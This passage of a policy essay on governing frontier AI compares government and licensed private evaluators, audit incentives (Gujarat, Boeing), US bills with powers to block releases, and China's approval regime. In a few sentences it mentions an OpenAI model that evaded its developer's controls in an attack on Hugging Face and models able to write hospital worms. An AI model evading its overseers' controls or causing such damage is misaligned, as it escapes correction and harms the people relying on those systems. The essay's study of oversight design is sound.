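Later critics said instead that the NRC was too cautious. An agency responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful power plants. The NRC authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand also contributed. In 2024, Congress told it to revise its mission statement to take account of nuclear power's benefits. Reviewers of frontier AI could have the same problem, since a model that finds flaws in hospital software may be too useful to delay without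 good reason. An evaluator that only tests and reports has less reason to be overcautious than one that must also approve each release.

Fixed terms have protected officials less than Congress intended. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that Congress could not protect the single director of the federal consumer finance agency from dismissal at will. A fixed term for CAISSI's director might therefore not stop a president determined to remove them. A statutory deadline for publishing results would be harder to evade, because it would still bind a new director and anyone could see if the centre missed it.

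## Private evaluators under public supervision

A legislature could let private organisations examine models and have officials only supervise them. METR already examines frontier models, but only by agreement with the developers, and no government body supervises it. An independent verification organisation, by contrast, would need a government licence and could lose it for examining models badly.

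### Who does what

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They think officials cannot turn broad safety goals into technical requirements fast enough, but that if the industry writes the requirements, companies end up deciding how much risk the public should bear. They would therefore have the government set the goals and license several private regulators, which would each devise their own tests and methods. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and could switch to another that was cheaper or more efficient.

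Suppose the goal is to stop models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company, then appoint experts to judge the companies that apply for licences. A company would get a licence if the experts thought its methods gave "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists, even when skilled attackers tried to get round the model's safeguards. The experts would keep re-examining the companies, and the government could suspend or revoke a licence. A company could hold licences from several governments, so one set of methods might satisfy both California and the EU even if their goals differed.

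Ball (2025) adapts the model in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety and security standards and audit each developer once a year. A body could withdraw its certificate from a developer that did not meet the standards, and the commission could revoke the licence of a body that, for example, ignored violations. Developers would choose whether to join, and those that did would get protection from some lawsuits. A developer that expected to fail could stay out, so Ball's scheme would not by itself create the legal duty to investigate that Ramakrishnan wants.

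### The case against a central regulator

Ball thinks a single government regulator would be too slow and too exposed to politics. He worries that developers could capture it, and that professions threatened by AI, such as law, medicine and teaching, could press one powerful agency for rules that protect their jobs. For example, they could seek a requirement that a licensed professional review a model's work.

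Agencies are also slow to adopt new technology, but evaluators will probably need advanced AI to test advanced AI. Congress often underfunds agencies, too. Ball cites the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which lacked money and used outdated computer systems even though both parties supported its work. He also expects companies to share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with an agency that might use it against them.

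CAISI's lack of money and its silence support part of Ball's argument, but Britain's better-funded institute still publishes unwelcome findings, and Ball accepts that both institutes had hired able people. His argument therefore fits the US government better than governments in general.

Private evaluators would also face political pressure, because somebody has to license them. Ball suggests a commission that might include the head of the White House science office and members chosen by the president and Congress. A president who disliked an evaluator's findings could press the commission to revoke the evaluator's licence. Ball would limit this danger by having the commission judge only technical competence and denying it broad power to make rules. Those limits would help, but evaluators would still know that the commission could close them down.

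Hadfield and Clark's solution to slow government works best where officials can count results. If private regulators oversaw self-driving cars, for example, the government could compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients without understanding the software. Catastrophes from frontier AI are too rare for such comparisons. Suppose a careless evaluator's clients together face a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careful evaluator's clients face 0.5%. After five years, the careless evaluator's clients would still have about a 90% chance of having avoided a catastrophe, compared with 98% for the careful evaluator's. Officials would instead have to judge the evaluators' methods, as the experts do in the biological weapons example, which takes much of the expertise the government was supposed to lack.

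Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need its own experts and a solid budget. They expect supervision to be easier partly because officials could watch five or ten private regulators instead of, say, a thousand companies. But only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so most of that advantage disappears.

### Evaluators that compete by being lenient

A developer in a hurry has a reason to hire an evaluator that asks few questions. Hadfield and Clark want evaluators to compete on cost and efficiency while the licence guarantees their quality. This works only if the government can tell good evaluators from bad ones.

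Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, use game theory to model evaluators who decide whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies that see that decision before choosing whether to take safety precautions. If the government does nothing, evaluators choose poor tests, because good ones cost more than they bring in. Paying every evaluator the same amount does not help, because those who use poor tests receive it too.

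If the government instead paid a bounty for each unsafe company an evaluator caught, a careful evaluator could lose money. Suppose good tests cost $1 million. Companies that know about the tests behave safely, so the evaluator catches nobody and loses the $1 million. Bova and colleagues recommend paying evaluators by default and withholding the money from any that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With a payment of $3 million, a careful evaluator keeps $2 million after its costs, while a careless one with an unsafe client gets nothing, provided the government finds out.

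If the government finds out only one time in five, the careless evaluator can expect to keep $2.4 million, and carelessness is again more profitable. The payment would have to exceed $5 million to make good tests worthwhile. These dollar figures are invented, but Bova and colleagues also conclude that their scheme needs a government that can monitor the AI market closely.

Ball relies on a penalty that falls on the evaluator's clients. If the commission revokes an evaluator's licence, every developer that evaluator certified loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid evaluators known to be lax. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. Even then, the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence if the evaluator's clients included two or three of the country's leading AI companies.

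The small number of developers also makes each evaluator more dependent on its clients. If three evaluators share five developers, at least one evaluator has at most one client and could go out of business if it lost that client. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a competitive market is hard to sustain when there are only two or three companies to regulate.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make private auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who is supposed to visit three times and measure their pollution.

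The scheme's rules were strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Both plants and auditors said that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit usually cost more than auditors charged, so some auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

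Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. Half of them, chosen at random, moved to the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
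- Independent technical staff made surprise visits to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors knew there was a 20% chance of a repeat visit, but not where or when it would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of these invented readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

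Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. In 2015, Gujarat made random assignment part of its official rules, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

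Because the experiment introduced all four changes together, it cannot show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The reports also went to a regulator that often punished violations and could close a plant. More honest reports might have had much less effect if nobody had been able to act on them.

Frontier AI is harder to audit than a factory. A second inspector can repeat a pollution reading at the same spot and compare it with the legal limit. Someone checking an AI evaluator could expose invented scores by rerunning the same tests on the same version of the model, but would also need to run some harder tests to find out whether the evaluator had chosen tests that were too easy.

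Random checks are also less effective when there are few audits. If an auditor in Gujarat faked ten readings, and each had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, inspectors would have an 89% chance of checking at least one. An AI evaluator that faked its only audit of the year would have a 20% chance of being checked. Because there are so few frontier developers, the government could check part of every audit instead.

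Credit ratings show a similar problem in a richer country. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling bonds usually paid the agencies that rated them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business to lose.

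Illinois's audit law has rules on conflicts of interest, but it still looks too much like the old system in Gujarat because developers hire their own auditors. California's AB 1 is closer to the reform that worked there, because the state would assign evaluators.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a wrong reading from a single sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the agency's behalf.

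The FAA has delegated work this way for decades, because it cannot employ enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft. The FAA used to appoint the company engineers who acted for it, and they reported to FAA staff. From 2009, Boeing chose these engineers, and they reported to Boeing managers. During the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful than it had first told the FAA. The officials who decided what training pilots needed did not learn of the change in time, and the pilots' manuals left MCAS out.

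Hadfield and Clark blame weak supervision. The FAA's oversight was badly underfunded, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes that it was inadequate. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people whom manufacturers select for this work, and made it illegal for their supervisors to interfere with them.

Boeing's reviewers were its own employees, so the case is weak evidence of how well independent evaluators would do. Hadfield and Clark treat it partly as a reason to use independent evaluators. But an outside evaluator could also miss a change that nobody told it about, and developers change their models much more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. A licensing law should therefore require developers to tell the evaluator about significant changes and let the evaluator question engineers without a manager present.

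### What "credibly neutral" requires

Ramakrishnan would accept "credibly neutral third-party experts" as an alternative to government institutions, but he explains why today's evaluators may not qualify. They depend on developers to voluntarily give them access to models, so they have a strong reason not to offend those developers. Former employees of the frontier developers also founded many of the leading evaluators and make up much of their staff. Several people at METR, for example, used to work at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

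Ramakrishnan thinks many of these experts probably still own substantial shares or options in their former employers, though he gives no figures. He raises these points to explain why injured people may struggle to find expert witnesses, but they apply just as well to a licensing scheme. Such ties do not always keep evaluators quiet, since METR has sharply criticised Anthropic's risk reports, but lawmakers drafting rules for all evaluators should not assume that every one will be as outspoken.

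Giving licensed evaluators a legal right of access to the model versions, records and staff they need would solve part of the problem, since a developer could no longer shut out a critic. The government would have to assign the evaluator, because a developer that chose its own could still replace a critic the next year.

Shareholdings need a separate rule. Suppose an evaluator's employee owns $2 million of shares in a developer, and a bad report would cut their value by 5%. Writing that report would cost her $100,000. If she owned shares in a competitor instead, she might profit from the report. Ball suggests the law could require staff to sell such shares. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so an employee who cannot sell them quickly should not work on evaluations of that company or its competitors.

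Ball also suggests barring people who recently worked in the industry from evaluators' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. The limit on staff should be set carefully, because former employees may know best where a developer's problems are likely to be. A board can more easily do without former employees, because its main job is to protect the evaluators from pressure.

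American accounting offers a partial model. Since 2002, a non-profit board has decided who may audit public companies, investigated auditors and set fines, and the law has limited what other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. That limit matters for AI too, because an evaluator hoping to win a large consulting contract from a developer has a reason to judge it leniently. But Congress did not adopt a proposal to make companies change auditors regularly, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

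### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord brings outside auditors into frontier AI with very few of these protections. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball. It set no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan reports that they agreed that by 31 December they would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

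By 31 January 2027, the companies should also have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House says each "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have any agreed standards to audit against.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release two new models in the spring before any audit was complete, and still be keeping its promise.

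The scope is also unclear. The auditor would "monitor model safety", which could mean months of testing or a quick check of the company's paperwork. The planned controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They would cover failures like the attack on Hugging Face, but might not cover a criminal who gets a model to write a worm.

The December commitments also do not specify what access the auditors will get, how companies will choose them, or whether anyone outside will see the results. A company that received a bad report could keep it private and hire a different auditor the following year.

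Some professional auditors want stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both authors work for auditing firms and might gain from such rules. But such undercutting probably did happen in Gujarat, where the usual price was too low to pay for proper measurements.

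| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | Apparently the developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed fee | Apparently the developer |
| Who repeats the measurements | Hardly anyone | Independent technical staff | Nobody specified |
| What the auditor checks against | Legal pollution limits | Legal pollution limits | Not specified |
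| Who can act on a bad report | A regulator that can close the plant | A regulator that can close the plant | The developer and its board |

The accord resembles the old system in the first three rows and is weaker in the last two. The share of false AI audits could still be lower than 29%, because AI companies and their auditors face far more public attention than a dye factory in Gujarat, and a large audit firm has a reputation to lose. But if an audit stays private, the public cannot judge its quality, so reputation gives the auditor less reason to be careful.

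The companies could fix much of this without waiting for Congress. They could pay into a common pool, let an outside body assign the auditors, have a second team repeat some of the tests, and agree to publish a summary of each audit by a fixed date. If each of the six companies paid $5 million a year, the pool would receive $30 million a year, three times CAISI's budget.

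## Powers to block or license a release

An audit under the White House accord can end with a report that only the developer and its board read. If a government evaluator finds that a new model can write the hospital worm and that a patient attacker can get past its safeguards, the law has to specify what happens to the release. It also has to specify what happens if the evaluator has not finished or cannot reach a conclusion.

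### What can follow a bad result

The mildest response is to publish the finding. Publication may deter customers, and a hospital that later sues can use it to show that the developer knew of the danger, but the developer can still release the model.

An order to correct requires the developer to fix the problem. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes close to this. Each private evaluator that wants a licence would have to submit a plan for how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer takes it.

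Under an earlier draft of the same bill, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that an evaluator had found too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. By July, the sponsors had given the blocking power to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order and defend it afterwards. This is faster than going to court first, but it also makes a mistaken or spiteful order easier to issue.

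Under licensing, a developer has no right to release a model without a licence. The authority can therefore block a release without issuing an order, either by refusing the licence or by not granting it.

Any of these powers needs a penalty large enough to deter a rich company. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer that defied an emergency order under the July bill would owe up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it might pay the fine and keep defying the order. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which executives would find harder to treat as a business expense.

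### Who waits, and who has to prove the case

Under a 1938 American statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the review. In September 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, and the 60 days restarted each time the company resubmitted it. She was still holding up the application when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress reversed the default by requiring FDA approval before a new drug could be sold.

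Kelsey's success shows that a blocking power can work, but it depended on a stubborn official who used the review deadline well. If the reviewer had missed the deadline, thalidomide would have gone on the market without a decision. While the application was pending, the company gave the drug to more than a thousand American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and 17 children in the United States were born with defects. A rule about the date of sale did not cover that use, just as a rule about public release does not cover a model that a developer is already using internally.

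The burden of proof matters when somebody does decide. An authority can make two errors: it can let out a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. Let *D* be the damage from releasing a dangerous model, *C* the cost of holding back a safe one, and *p* the chance that the model is dangerous. Holding the model back is worthwhile if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

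Suppose a dangerous model would do $50 billion of damage, and permanently blocking a safe one would cost society $10 billion. Permanently blocking a model then makes sense only if the chance that it is dangerous is above about 17%. A month's delay might cost only $500 million. If a month of further testing would show whether the model is dangerous, the delay is worthwhile once that chance passes 1%.

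In the invented example earlier, a model that one test flagged had a 14% chance of being dangerous. On these figures, this chance would justify a month's delay but not a ban. A flag from a second, unrelated test raised the chance to 72%, which would justify a ban. A law should therefore let officials impose a short halt on weaker evidence than a long halt requires.

The wording of the legal test for delaying a release can matter as much as who bears the burden of proof. Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more than 50% likely to be true. If the government had to prove to that standard that a model was dangerous, it would lose its case for a month's delay if the probability of danger was 14%, or even 40%. But if the statute requires only a material risk, a judge can be quite sure that a 14% risk exists.

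### The proposals in Congress

None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. The table shows how they differ. "Private evaluators" are independent verification organisations or similar bodies.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | It seems unacceptably dangerous, or poses an immediate danger | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
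| MONITOR Act | Private evaluators | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Until the regulator approves it | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private evaluators | Commerce Secretary | It presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July, since revised |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators, whom developers may pay | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Under revision in October |
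| Senate talks | In dispute | The government | It judges the model unsafe | Stalled in September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | The statute itself | Until it meets safety criteria | Sent to committee, September 2025 |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the bill that Hashim and colleagues describe as full licensing. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal was a predecessor. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the 2025 bill would bar the deployment of any advanced system until the system met the required criteria. Breaking the rules would cost at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

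The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify. In a press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". But Hashim and colleagues read the draft text, which the sponsors published on 2 December, as also requiring models to meet government standards before internal or external deployment and letting the Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A model that would help terrorists make a weapon over two years might be unacceptably dangerous without posing an immediate danger, so the Secretary might be able to block it under the draft text but not under the emergency authority Jacobs describes.

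The draft would also give CAISI powers beyond releases. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal in the table would let officials intervene so early.

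The emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the draft's other measures would start only 18 months after Congress passed the bill. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would not have the government evaluators who are supposed to tell the Secretary when to do so.

### How an emergency order would work

The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets out the procedure in the most detail. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with the Democrat Lori Trahan and others. Trahan's later revision keeps private evaluators and a power to block releases. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three newest bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

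Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington.

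This fits the arithmetic above quite well, since a longer halt requires more evidence. Together, the two orders could last 135 days. After that, the model could be released unless the Secretary acted again, so the default would still favour release. That might be a problem if nobody had found a way to make the model safe in four and a half months, but officials would at least have to look at it again to make the fresh finding.

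The bill's trigger, an "imminent catastrophic risk", is broader than it sounds. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk, much as California's law does, as a foreseeable and material *risk* of a disaster. Read literally, this means the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster itself can be years away. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly. Congress should specify whether the disaster must also be imminent, because that determines whether the Secretary could stop a model that a terrorist would need two years to exploit.

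The bill's private evaluators would apply a different standard, judging whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model failed this standard but posed no imminent risk, the evaluator could press for corrections, but the Secretary could not issue an emergency order. A model could also pass and still pose a risk that justified an order, because the standard for an order does not include benefits.

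Blocking a release requires knowing that it is coming. The July bill would make developers publish a report "before or when" they deploy a new model, according to Trahan's summary, so a developer could post the report and the weights at the same time. The very largest developers would have an evaluator with access to their records at any time, who would probably see a release coming, but smaller frontier developers would not. An order that arrives an hour after an open release is nearly useless, because people will already have copied the weights.

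A required waiting period would give evaluators more time. A bill to create an AI Safety Board provides for 45 days of access, compared with up to 30 days under the June executive order and the ten business days that METR had for some of its evaluations. But a waiting period can still expire before the tests are finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a federal blueprint that lets developers go ahead if the review runs late, saying that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". That capacity is small, because CAISI's budget is $10 million. Under licensing, the same shortage would delay releases, because models would wait while a few dozen people reviewed them.

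### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, *Politico* obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

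The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the suspension. A private evaluator that found such a risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). An evaluator that noticed the danger on the third day of a 60-day assessment could wait until day 63 to report it. The July FRONTIER text also allows 72 hours but counts them from when the evaluator determines that the risk exists, which would remove much of the delay.

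The evaluations would be periodic, so a new model would not necessarily have to wait for the next one before release. The FRONTIER text lets the Secretary act first and justify the order at a hearing, while Anthropic's draft would let the model stay in use as the department argued its case before the judge. Judges can act within days in an emergency. They would also be a useful check on an administration with a grudge against a company, which Anthropic has some reason to want after the government shut down Fable 5 based on verbal evidence.

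Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, links to criticism by Ramakrishnan and others and argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He says it arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, mainly because it would prevent other federal agencies from suspending a model under the framework. The July FRONTIER text has a similar clause, which makes its emergency order the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Both clauses reduce the government's present freedom to improvise, but the FRONTIER Act offers a much stronger power in return.

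Anthropic said within days that it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow an "imminent" trigger can be. OpenAI's model had evaded its developer's controls, which is one of the three causes in Anthropic's draft. But it had not killed anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so the department would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen. Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. MONITOR requires approval only before release, which might come months after an accident in the laboratory.

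### The stalled Senate talks

For a few weeks in September, a Senate bill looked likely to overtake the others. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce the bill within a week. The negotiators were Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, gives the terms, citing Reuters. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court.

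The main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill before the November election. All the bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

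Officials have been making these decisions without a statute written for the purpose. The Center for American Progress describes the White House's clearance of GPT-5.6 in July as formalising government approval of frontier releases. In August, the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration which laws it meant to use and which officials would decide. The alternative to the bills in 2026 was a secret framework and an export control order, not the free market that licensing opponents tend to compare them with. Under the July FRONTIER text, Anthropic would have received written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date when it had to withdraw Fable 5.

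### China's approval system

China already runs something close to a licensing system for chatbots. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. That covers almost any general-purpose chatbot. A company cannot lawfully launch such a service until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, accepts its filing. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

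A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, explains how a company should assess itself. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of individuals' rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When the model answers a random sample of 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer.

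That last requirement is sensible, and Western proposals could borrow it. It stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything, so the test covers both errors an approval system can make: allowing something harmful and blocking something harmless. The pass marks are also public, unlike the score that makes a model "covered" under the American executive order.

But the system mainly tests what a chatbot says. The pass mark is 90%, so a model can pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for political remarks, but it is far too high if the bad answers are working computer worms. The 2024 document told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no tests for these abilities. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they barely cover internal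 use.

China's experience is therefore good evidence that a government can make hundreds of AI services wait for permission without destroying the industry. DeepSeek, for example, developed under this system. China's experience is much weaker evidence that an approval system can detect catastrophic dangers, because its reviews hardly test for them.

### What drug approval cost

Drug regulation has the longest record of what happens when products must wait for approval. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 law, which reversed the default and required companies to prove that a drug worked. He found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, and that the law did little to raise the proportion of new drugs that were effective. He estimated that the net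 cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on the drugs they bought.

His critics pointed out that new drugs were already becoming rarer before the law took effect, perhaps because chemists had made the easy discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate the two causes by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the law caused a substantial part of the decline, but not all of it.

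Peltzman may also have underestimated the benefits. He judged drugs largely by whether doctors went on prescribing them, which assumes that doctors soon notice when a drug doesn't work. The government's review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 found that about a thousand of some 3,400 products were ineffective, and doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. Eight years of data also provide very little evidence about disasters as rare as thalidomide.

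Hiring more reviewers seems to have recovered some of the loss. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and in return the FDA has agreed to target dates for its decisions. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while patients lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. A body reviewing frontier models would need both enough staff and the freedom to miss a deadline when the evidence was troubling.

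### Setting the standard of proof by severity

Drug trials also show how an authority could decide how much evidence to require. The FDA normally accepts a 2.5% chance that a worthless drug will pass its trial by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what that figure should be for different diseases. A lower threshold lets fewer useless or harmful drugs through but rejects more good ones. The harm from rejecting a good drug depends on what happens to patients without it.

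For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, they calculated that the threshold should be about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, they calculated 1.2% to 1.5%. By these figures, the FDA's usual standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

By the same reasoning, AI releases should not all face the same standard of proof. Giving a hacking-capable model to 50 hospitals so that they can repair their own software has a large benefit and a limited risk, and the decision is easy to reverse. Publishing the model's weights could cause greater harm, which nobody could undo. The formula given earlier would set a much lower threshold for blocking the open release, because *D* is larger. An authority that can only approve or block the model as a whole cannot treat the two releases differently.

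The method only partly transfers to AI. Isakov and colleagues had trial statistics and figures for the years of life lost to each disease, but nobody has such figures for *D* or *p* when the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened. An AI authority can use the reasoning to decide which releases need stronger evidence, but not to calculate a precise threshold.

Drugs and models also differ in who gets hurt. Most of a drug's risk falls on a patient who has agreed to take it and may benefit, but the hospital's patient had no dealings with the model that wrote the worm. Drug injuries usually come one at a time, so doctors can spot a pattern and stop prescribing the drug, whereas a worm can hit thousands of hospitals before anyone understands it. Both differences make advance approval more valuable for AI than for drugs.

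One argument against these powers is that they can delay a release. A drug may stay useful for decades, so a year's delay takes away only a small part of its value. But a frontier model may lose its lead in months, and a delay of that length could take away most of the release's value to its developer. The public would lose less if a rival offered a similar model in the meantime.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

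A licence costs a large company proportionately less than a small one. If each review cost a developer $20 million in staff time, computing and documents, it would take 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion and 40% of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models when the debate began, which adds to the concern that licensing would favour the leading companies.

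Drug regulation gives some support to the worry that licensing favors large companies. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas, in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), found that the FDA's rules severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug companies. The largest companies' productivity fell much less, and they gained sales because they had fewer competitors.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies, and the bills mostly try to. The July FRONTIER text requires a private evaluator only for developers that, over three years, had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers. A start-up could therefore grow for years before it had to pay for a review. The FRONTIER text's emergency orders could reach any frontier developer, but an order would cost a start-up money only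 if its model appeared dangerous.

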